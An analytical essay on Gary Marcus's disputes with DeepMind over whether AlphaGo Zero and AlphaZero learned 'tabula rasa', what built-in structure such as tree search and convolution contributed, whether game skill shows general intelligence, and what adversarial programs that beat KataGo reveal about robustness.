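# Gary Marcus's critiques of DeepMind's claims, from AlphaZero to Gato

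## What DeepMind claimed and what Marcus disputed

Between 2018 and 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly disputed how DeepMind described its best-known artificial intelligence systems. DeepMind is the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. Marcus seldom denied that the systems worked, but he disagreed with what DeepMind's researchers concluded from the results. They claimed that the later Go programs had learned from a blank slate and that the methods behind them were general. In 2022, one senior researcher also claimed that the field needed only larger models to reach human-level AI.

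### The critic and the laboratory

Marcus came to AI from psychology, where his early work dealt with how children acquire language. Marcus (2001), in *The algebraic mind*, rejected the common assumption that a mind made of neurons cannot also manipulate symbols, which means computing with explicit symbols, variables and rules, as algebra and ordinary software do. Marcus (2003), in the book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, split the idea into three hypotheses, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that the mind represents relations between variables. Someone who knows that ducks like to swim need not store the fact again for Daffy and for Donald, because "duck" serves as a placeholder for any duck. The second is that the mind represents structure, so that a book on a table differs from a table on a book although the parts are the same.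 The third is that it distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general. Marcus thought neural networks could still succeed, and that those that implemented these abilities were the most likely to.

A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of those connections until the outputs fit the examples. Marcus's doubts about such networks go back to a small experiment from the 1990s, which he described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. He trained networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training never called for a 1 in the last place, whereas the rule "output equals input" covers odd numbers too. These networks had a single hidden layer and were tiny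 by later standards, so the result is a reason to test bigger systems but doesn't show that they would fail too. Much of what Marcus wrote about DeepMind raises the same suspicion, that a system may perform well near its training data without having learned the rule.

Marcus also had a professional stake in the dispute. He and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016. Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, reported that the company vowed to surpass the deep learning systems of Google and Facebook. Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, attributed its value to its 15 staff, since it had reportedly published no research and offered no product. So Marcus was arguing for an alternative that he had not yet shown to work at a level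 near DeepMind's. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, still presented it as a proposal for a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach".

DeepMind's ambition extended beyond games from the beginning. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, co-founder Demis Hassabis (2024) said the laboratory was founded in 2010 to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as a human being), with games as "the perfect proving ground". In March 2016, during AlphaGo's most famous match, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that the aim was "not just to beat games" and that games were a useful testbed for algorithms. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, called their methods general-purpose and so hoped to extend them one day to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. A win at Go was therefore supposed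 to be evidence of progress towards something broader, an inference Marcus repeatedly disputed.

### Learning by trial, by self-play and with search

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* illustrates it with Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The program receives only the pixels on the screen and the score, with no explanation of what a ball or a paddle is. It tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more points. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers does the learning.

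In self-play, a program produces its own training data by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. A Go program can learn this way without human games, beginning with random moves for both black and white. The rules determine the winner at the end of each game, and the network learns something from that result about the positions that came before.

DeepMind first trained one of the networks in AlphaGo, its 2016 program, on 30 million moves from human experts' games, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning through self-play then improved that network and helped train another, which estimated the likely winner from any position. AlphaGo chose its moves by combining both networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that looks ahead by simulating many lines of play and keeping statistics on each move.

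That combination makes AlphaGo a hybrid system in Marcus's sense, one that joins neural networks to symbolic parts. The symbolic part is the search, which programmers wrote to work on an explicit tree of moves and countermoves. Marcus made this point before AlphaGo faced the world champion. Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own hybrid project, praised him at the time for noticing that the press was celebrating AlphaGo as "deep learning" even though it also depended on game-tree search.

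DeepMind and Marcus do not always use the word "hybrid" in the same way. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis applied it to AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and explained that the team had built evolutionary and physical constraints into the architecture. Marcus, talking to Hoffmann, called AlphaFold "neurosymbolic". It is not clear whether building in such constraints amounts to manipulating symbols.

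### The systems and the phrases

Five systems matter to the dispute:

- 2015, the Atari player (DQN): by Google DeepMind's account, this program learned 49 Atari video games from the raw pixels and an instruction to maximise the score.
- 2016, AlphaGo: the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul.
- October 2017, AlphaGo Zero: this successor learned Go from self-play without any human games, and after three days of training beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.
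- December 2017, AlphaZero: Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more generic form of the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and defeated a leading program in each.
- May 2022, Gato: Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network on 604 tasks, which ranged from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm.

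Marcus's objections focused on a few short phrases. One is in the title of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. Its abstract describes the program as "starting tabula rasa" (from a blank slate), by which DeepMind meant that it began learning with no human examples and no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. The title omits the exception for the rules, which the abstract states. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the new technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The AlphaZero team then used "tabula rasa" again, for "many challenging domains".

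Marcus responded in January 2018, after two lectures at the NIPS machine-learning conference, a short conversation there with Hassabis, and a public debate with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) interpreted the phrases as an argument for empiricism, the doctrine that knowledge comes from experience rather than anything inborn. This reading is stronger than DeepMind's definition strictly requires. Checking whether the program was given "nothing beyond the rules" means asking which other facts about Go were built into it, but comparing it to John Locke's blank sheet of paper means counting the search procedure and the network's design as well.

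Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind and one of Gato's senior authors, posted "The Game is Over!" on Twitter on 14 May 2022, adding "It's all about scale now!" Scale here means larger models, more data and more computing power. He labelled the post as his opinion, and The Next Web, which printed the thread in full, observed that DeepMind itself had not gone so far as to attribute general intelligence to Gato. Unlike a title and an abstract in *Nature*, which commit seventeen authors, the tweet commits only de Freitas, so an objection that succeeds against him may leave DeepMind's published claims untouched. Marcus replied that month in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He allowed that the wording might be deliberately provocative, and said he had picked on de Freitas only for stating openly what many in the field were thinking.

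### Built-in structure, reach and scale

The dispute involves three questions that are often conflated but have separate answers: how much the designers built in before learning began, how far the resulting skill extends beyond the training tasks, and whether more scale will be enough to produce AGI without a fundamentally new idea.

AlphaZero shows why it helps to separate what a program starts with from how many tasks it can do. Even if AlphaZero began with nothing except the rules, as DeepMind said, that would be little evidence of breadth. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the one that went unbeaten in 100 games against the chess program Stockfish had never learned Go. The word "general" in the paper's title describes the learning algorithm, which carried over from game to game almost unchanged, rather than any single trained player.

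Gato had a much wider range than any instance of AlphaZero, because one network with one set of connection strengths handled hundreds of tasks. But its start was nowhere near "tabula rasa" in DeepMind's sense, since it learned from recordings of specialist agents and from text and images that people had produced. So a system can be broad without starting blank, and AlphaZero may be an example of the reverse.

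Neither case settles the question of scale. The specialist agents that supplied Gato's Atari data still outscored it at those games, and Reed and colleagues suggested that added capacity or a different training method might close the gap. If added capacity did close it, we would know that scale improves scores on games the network has already seen, but not whether it also yields competence at tasks unlike anything in the training data, which AGI would require. Someone could also accept everything Marcus said about the machinery inside AlphaZero and still agree about scale with de Freitas, who was betting on large all-purpose networks and not on game programs with search attached.

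Still, both sides had reasons to merge the questions. Marcus believes that general intelligence needs a good deal of innate structure, meaning the algorithms, ways of representing things and knowledge that a system has before it learns. If he is right, a system that starts as a blank slate will not get far, skills that depend on structure made for one game will stay narrow, and enlarging a network that lacks the right structure will not fix it. DeepMind's researchers reasoned that less human input led to more generality. When Silver and Hassabis listed what they had removed in AlphaGo Zero, such as the hand-engineered inputs of earlier versions, they wrote that the changes made the system stronger and "more general". That may be true of the algorithm, but whether the resulting skill applies more widely needs separate evidence.

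### What Marcus granted

At the outset of the 2018 paper, Marcus called AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together "a marvel of AI engineering" and wrote that he was not questioning whether they worked. He also claimed them as partial support for his own position, because a structured hybrid of deep learning and tree search was closer to what he had been recommending than an ordinary image-recognition network was. In a footnote, he wrote that he objected only to the empiricist interpretation of this work, not to DeepMind's research programme as a whole.

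Marcus also saw merit in the Go programs' strategy of reaching top performance with some built-in knowledge and then removing as much of it as possible. He wrote that Hassabis's 2017 conference talk was "perhaps the finest example" of this strategy he had seen. But he cautioned that the small amount of built-in knowledge that suffices for two-player board games with no hidden information may not suffice for anything else.

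Marcus had already conceded that the programs win at Go and chess, so another decisive win would not have answered his argument. Evidence against it would have been a program that reached the same level without search, or a single trained player that could apply its skill to unfamiliar games.

Marcus had disputed only the interpretation of the Go programs, but with Gato he disputed the performance too. He wrote that Gato "still doesn't really work" and pointed to its unreliable answers. He did credit it with "cross-modal feats never seen before in AI", meaning that it worked across text, images and physical actions, and he saw nothing wrong in principle with pursuing scale as one hypothesis among several.

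## Did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn without built-in knowledge?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could count as blank slates by DeepMind's definition but not by Marcus's stricter one. The label matters less than which parts of the programs learned and how much of their playing strength came from the parts that did not.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network that changes during training with a tree search algorithm that stays fixed. For any position s, the network outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's connection strengths, θ, start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

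Silver and colleagues trained the network by repeating this loop:

1. From the current position, the search simulates 800 lines of play. Each line follows moves that have a high probability in p, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the record of every move on the way there.
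2. The search turns its visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π. Moves that still look good after many simulations collect the most visits, so π usually favours stronger moves than p does.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. An optimisation procedure adjusts θ slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network was: l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The adjusted network guides the next searches.

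The first term of the loss is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term grows when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. If 80% of the search's visits went to a move that the network had given a probability of 10%, that move adds about 1.8 to the loss, compared with about 0.2 if the network had given it 80%. The last term, in which c is a constant, penalizes large connection strengths, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the training games.

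So the search does more than choose moves during a match. It also produces π, which the network learns to imitate.

The network is convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, three points by three in AlphaGo Zero, across the whole board. A layer that can detect a shape of stones in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere else without learning it again. This property, translational invariance, suits Go because the rules treat nearly every point alike. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that it suits chess less well, since a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move.

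### Marcus's formula

Marcus expressed his objection as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. The table below applies the formula to four DeepMind programs, including MuZero, which appeared after Marcus wrote. It counts the rules of a game under *r*, as Marcus does, although they could just as easily be called knowledge.

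| Program | a: algorithms | r: representations | k: knowledge | e: experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2015) | Reinforcement learning | Pixels, score and joystick moves; convolution | No knowledge of particular games | Play on Atari games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Reinforcement learning, tree search | Search tree, Go board and rules; convolution | Symmetries of the Go board | 4.9 million self-play games in the three-day run |
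| AlphaZero (2017) | Reinforcement learning, tree search | Search tree, a board and rules for each game; convolution | Typical game length and number of legal moves | 21 million games of Go, 24 million of shogi, 44 million of chess |
| MuZero (2019) | Reinforcement learning, tree search over a learned model | Search tree, boards or pixels, legal moves in the current position; convolution | Exploration settings from AlphaZero's board games | Self-play at board games, 20 billion frames of Atari |

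All of these programs started with some built-in structure. Marcus pointed out that the search, the convolutional layers, the rules and the symmetries came from DeepMind's programmers, not from reinforcement learning. The Atari-playing program had much less of this structure, and he assumed that it could not have reached the top level at Go without changes. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed its strength partly to the extra structure, and that its success illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff".

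The comparison with the Atari player is the weakest part of the argument. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the failure, but his only reason was that the attempt would have been easy. Even if it did fail, the two programs differ in so many ways that the failure would not show which addition mattered.

By Marcus's own argument, no program could be a blank slate in his strict sense. He cited mathematical results, including the No Free Lunch theorem, to show that neither a nor r can ever be zero, because every learner must have some initial way of generalising from its examples. We therefore learn little about AlphaGo Zero in particular by showing that it isn't a blank slate. His claim that specific built-in parts made a large difference is more informative.

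### What DeepMind disclosed

DeepMind had published most of the facts that Marcus used. The methods section of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* lists AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge: the rules, a scoring method, the 19 × 19 layout of the input, and the symmetries of Go under rotation, reflection and exchange of colours. Its stated purpose is to identify what someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same general type. The list omits tree search because that would work unchanged in the new game.

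Silver and colleagues gave a similar list for AlphaZero. It includes the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much random noise the program adds to try unusual moves, and the typical length of a game, which sets when to stop a long game of chess or shogi and call it a draw.

"Tabula rasa" was therefore a defined term, but readers had to go beyond the title and abstract to find out what it left out. Even by DeepMind's definition, the abstracts are slightly overstated. Go's symmetries can be worked out from its rules, but the typical length of a chess game is a fact about how games go in practice. These extras are small and seem unlikely to explain a victory over Stockfish. Leaving out search and convolution is more serious for a reader who takes "tabula rasa" in Locke's sense, as Marcus did.

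### How much the built-in parts contributed

The claim that AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples is well supported. DeepMind's Go team trained a second network with the same architecture on games between people. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The team also matched a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but added human games and handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11.

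AlphaZero did not need the symmetries of the Go board either. AlphaGo Zero had used them to make eight versions of every training position and to rotate or reflect positions at random during search. Marcus noted that DeepMind left these techniques out of its chess experiments, and he saw this as a human choice fitted to the game. But Silver and colleagues left them out for all three games, including Go, where AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This was not a controlled comparison, since AlphaZero had trained on more than four times as many games and the team had changed other parts of the procedure. A program can therefore reach this level without the symmetries, but it may need to train on more games.

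How AlphaZero represented moves mattered little. For chess, the team arranged possible moves by starting square, direction and distance, which reflects how the pieces move. When they instead used a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, they found that training was slightly slower and the final result "almost identical".

Other design choices had large effects. The Go team compared network designs by training each on the same set of games. Replacing the older design with a residual network, in which connections skip over some layers, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Using one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions added roughly 600 more. This is better evidence for Marcus than his Atari comparison, because the training data stayed the same. However, residual networks came from image recognition, so their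 gain came from a general design rather than knowledge of Go.

Search made the biggest difference. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network just played its most probable move. The lower rating is close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144), but far below that of the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). Search probably contributed more than this 2,130-point gap, because the network had learned by imitating the search's results.

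### MuZero and the Atari prediction

Marcus also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had on its own. Less than two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that could play both. The paper did not cite Marcus, so it was not a direct reply.

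AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead. Its network first converts the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also estimates move probabilities (p) and the expected result (v) from each hidden state. The hidden state need not match the real board, because the network is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards accurately over five simulated steps.

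MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and matched its superhuman level at chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, with a human tester's score set at 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program. MuZero outscored that program in 42 of the games.

The abstract says that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules, which again is a little too strong. The program still received the legal moves for the current position, though not for later positions in its search. For chess, the team also extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. They used 800 simulations per move in board games but 50 in Atari.

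Marcus's prediction failed for knowledge of particular games, because MuZero played both board games and Atari games with less of it than AlphaZero had used for board games alone. The prediction holds up better if algorithms count as built-in knowledge, since MuZero kept the tree search and added a learned model and a more general way of handling rewards.

MuZero's performance on Ms. Pac-Man suggests that search can help in Atari games, though Marcus had written that it was of little value for them because they mostly call for short-term tactics. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's method with one that used no search, the program learned the game more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This result supports both Marcus's view that built-in structure matters and DeepMind's view that tree search is a general method and shouldn't count as knowledge of a game.

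### Networks that play without search

Later work removed search from play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

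The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search. Without search, it solved 82.0% when it chose moves by v and 56.1% when it chose them by p. In a tournament between programs, however, the transformer was rated 2,299 and AlphaZero with search was rated 2,470.

Search had only moved from play to training, since every training example came from Stockfish, itself a search engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) described the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in some completely won positions, because the network tended to drift between ways of winning. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing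 Transformer* (2026), the Leela team's own network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities, but it too learned with tree search, through AlphaZero's self-play method.

The transformer result also bears on Marcus's claim about convolution. He had written that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could match its Go results, with similar training time, without convolution or something that did the same job. A transformer doesn't use convolution, so it has to learn which squares are neighbours. In a smaller test by Ruoss and colleagues, a transformer solved 83.3% of puzzles and a convolutional network similar to AlphaZero's solved 17.3%. But they had not tuned the convolutional network much and expected a specialised one to do far better. Marcus could still be right about Go, because they tested chess, where convolution is a poorer fit.

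A network can also develop something like search by itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was given no search procedure and no explicit model of the puzzle. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity, for each square, how the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and they improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

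To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered its internal activity to represent a longer route than the player would normally take. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the longer route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. When they did the same for a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

So programmers do not always have to supply search. Here they did supply a convolutional network, an internal grid that matched the puzzle's 8 × 8 board, and three rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment. Marcus thought that people probably learn tree search too, by combining more basic innate abilities, so the result contradicts him less directly than it may seem to.

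### What should be innate

Marcus had proposed a list of such abilities in a debate with LeCun at New York University on 5 October 2017. He drew it from *The algebraic mind* and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on what infants know:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between kinds and individuals
- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
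- a way to represent what one can do with an object
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance
- the ability to weigh costs and benefits

According to Marcus, when the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun said that none of the ten items needed to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun's best-known work, on convolution, builds in translational invariance. In 1989 LeCun had concluded that generalisation improves as "the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". But the two positions are compatible, because a system can benefit from built-in knowledge that it could also have learned from more data.

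AlphaZero is a poor test of most of the list, because a board game's objects and places are already marked out. MuZero's Atari results are a better test. MuZero achieved record scores from pixels without a built-in notion of objects or causes, so Atari does not require those two items, though harder tasks may. Marcus himself called the positive half of his argument the weaker one, because nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

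DeepMind's researchers had already made a principled case for learning. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), including Hassabis and de Freitas, replied to the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his co-authors, who had argued that humanlike AI needs rich models of physics and of other minds. The DeepMind group agreed that such models are needed but wanted machines to learn them. Engineers can write down a model of physics because a mature science exists, but the group doubted that anyone could do the same for human conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They added that even a hand-built model depends on its designer's experience.

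Botvinick and colleagues accepted built-in knowledge if it was generic, such as translational invariance, so they were not defending the blank slate. Marcus's evidence about convolution counts against the phrase "tabula rasa" but not against the position that Hassabis had signed. Their disagreement with Marcus was over how specific the built-in structure should be and whether people should design it by hand.

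Some defenders of learning reply that innate structure is itself learned, because evolution is learning on a longer timescale. Marcus called this one of the weakest rejoinders he had heard. If "learning" means any change over time, he wrote, then rock formations are a product of learning too. Evolution produces creatures with prior knowledge, and a newborn ibex on a cliff is better off with some of it. He is right that the ibex's abilities are innate wherever they came from, but the rejoinder raises the question of whether engineers have to design such structure themselves. Botvinick and colleagues described systems that learn how to learn by practicing many tasks, and so acquire prior knowledge that nobody wrote by hand. If a new program started out with knowledge acquired this way, that knowledge would be innate by Marcus's formula, even though a machine had learned it.

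## Does skill at games show general intelligence?

DeepMind called AlphaZero's algorithm general, but Marcus was asking about the intelligence of the players it produced. The word "general" can mean at least four things here:

- **General algorithm:** the same learning procedure can train programs for many tasks.
- **Multi-task agent:** one trained program can do many tasks.
- **Transfer:** a program does a new task better, or learns it faster, because of what it learned on earlier ones.
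- **Robustness:** a program still performs well after small changes to a familiar task.

AlphaZero was a general algorithm but not a multi-task agent, since each game had its own network. DeepMind did not test whether the chess network could learn shogi faster than an untrained one. The closest thing to a robustness test was a series of matches against Stockfish that started from 12 popular human openings. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won these convincingly, but it had often played those openings in training, so the matches did not test it on unfamiliar openings.

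### Why board games are weak evidence

In Go, chess and shogi, both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules never change. A computer given the rules can simulate games perfectly and produce as much training data as its owners will pay for. Marcus thought this made such games especially suited to "a brute force, big data approach". Most problems outside games lack at least some of these features. He concluded that AlphaZero's methods might well work for similar games, but "with diminishing effectiveness the further one moves from its core cases".

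Some of Marcus's examples were games. Civilization requires decisions under uncertainty and trade-offs between farming and arms, Diplomacy requires players to form coalitions, and charades requires acting and language. He also pointed out that DeepStack, a successful poker program, needed different built-in structures from AlphaZero's.

This argument limits what the victories prove, but it doesn't show that the methods would fail elsewhere. Marcus complained that DeepMind had not tested them there. Reinforcement learning did later work in some games with hidden information. DeepMind's DeepNash, for example, learned Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. It used a learning method designed for hidden information, without tree search, which also fits Marcus's expectation that different kinds of game would need different methods.

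Marcus also wrote that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to handle small changes to Go, such as a board of another size or the aim of losing. This was a fair description of AlphaZero but not a limit of its method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, randomly varying some of the rules, and it learned to play all of these versions. KataGo is therefore a small-scale multi-task agent, but it is weaker evidence of transfer because its training included the variations.

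### Concepts or surface patterns?

Marcus also charged that trained agents do not learn the concepts that people see in their play. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gives the example of Breakout, in which DeepMind's Atari player learned to send the ball through a gap at the side of the bricks and score from behind them. A widely shared video said the program "realizes" that digging a tunnel is the best technique. Marcus replied that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular situations.

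Marcus's main evidence came from researchers at Vicarious, an AI startup. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a successor to DeepMind's Atari player, on a standard version of Breakout. They then changed the game and tested A3C without further training. They compared it with their own program, Schema Networks, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. The table shows the average scores.

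| Change to the game | A3C, from the image | A3C, with objects labelled | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

In another test, hitting bricks of some colours gained a point and hitting others lost one. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other. A3C showed no preference for the good half, whereas Schema Networks aimed for it.

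These results fit Marcus's charge, but they are less decisive than he suggested. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far it fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, compared with the 20 billion that MuZero used for each Atari game, so A3C may have played poorly even with the paddle in its usual position. The test with coloured bricks is stronger evidence, because both programs had stopped improving by the end of training.

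Vicarious's Schema Networks relied on a separate vision system to identify the objects, and Marcus acknowledged in a footnote that it apparently lacked the ability of DeepMind's Atari player to learn many games. It was more robust within Breakout but less general than DeepMind's algorithm.

Marcus extended the criticism to DeepMind's business in an August 2019 essay for *Wired*. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a news summary of the essay, gives DeepMind's losses as $572 million in the latest year and more than $1 billion over three years. The first figure matches the loss of about £470 million in its 2018 accounts. Marcus accepted that the losses could be an investment in research, but suggested that the lack of a payoff pointed to a problem with deep reinforcement learning. He thought the technique was close to memorisation and worked badly when the world changed.

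The losses are poor evidence for that conclusion, since a laboratory can lose money on good research. DeepMind later reported a profit of £43.8 million for 2020, but this is not good evidence against the conclusion either. The company's revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, so the profit does not show what its game-playing methods were worth to outside customers.

### The programs that beat KataGo

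Better evidence for Marcus came from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the whole ring was about to be captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the second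 adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary played Go poorly, and amateurs could beat it. It won only because it had found a specific weakness, which other Go programs shared. People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top program. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, includes one of his wins against KataGo with 100,000 simulations per move. He had no computer help during play.

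DeepMind's own researchers had found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero, so the problem was not peculiar to KataGo. Wang and colleagues describe this work, by Finbarr Timbers and others, including three of AlphaZero's authors. The Timbers team's adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

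- **Training on the trap.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The updated program beat the original adversary, but a new one with a larger ring won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, won 91% against an earlier update at 512 simulations.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. A new adversary then beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round still won 42% at 65,536.
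- **A different network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution had caused the blind spot. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 simulations.

The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any one known attack was fairly easy, but none of the defended programs withstood a newly trained adversary. The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions that expose its mistakes.

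Marcus had earlier said he would be astonished if a Go program matched DeepMind's without convolution or a substitute. The researchers estimated that their transformer reached the level of top human players when given enough search. But it was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation, so the result does not refute Marcus's claim about comparable training time.

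In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus wrote that Pelrine's victory showed we can never be sure that such systems "can extend what they know to novel circumstances". This seems right for Go. The rules had not changed and the adversary's moves were legal, yet KataGo misjudged positions that amateurs can learn to handle. This is a clear failure of robustness in the kind of game that Marcus had considered most favourable to these methods. His comparison with driverless cars and chatbots is more speculative, since those systems learn differently.

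KataGo can still fairly be said to play Go. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". KataGo can't learn between games, whereas a person who lost to the same trick a few times would probably start looking for it.

### DeepMind's case for reward

In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended DeepMind's approach. They argued that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich environment has to develop many abilities. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, move through trees, remember where it hid its food and deal with other squirrels. Designers would therefore not need a separate objective for each ability. They conjectured that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

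By this reasoning, AlphaZero's skill would not show general intelligence either. A chessboard is not a rich environment, so an agent could win every game on it without learning anything about language or physical objects. The argument supports the claim that the algorithm is general, but the algorithm's other benefits depend on an environment that nobody had yet built.

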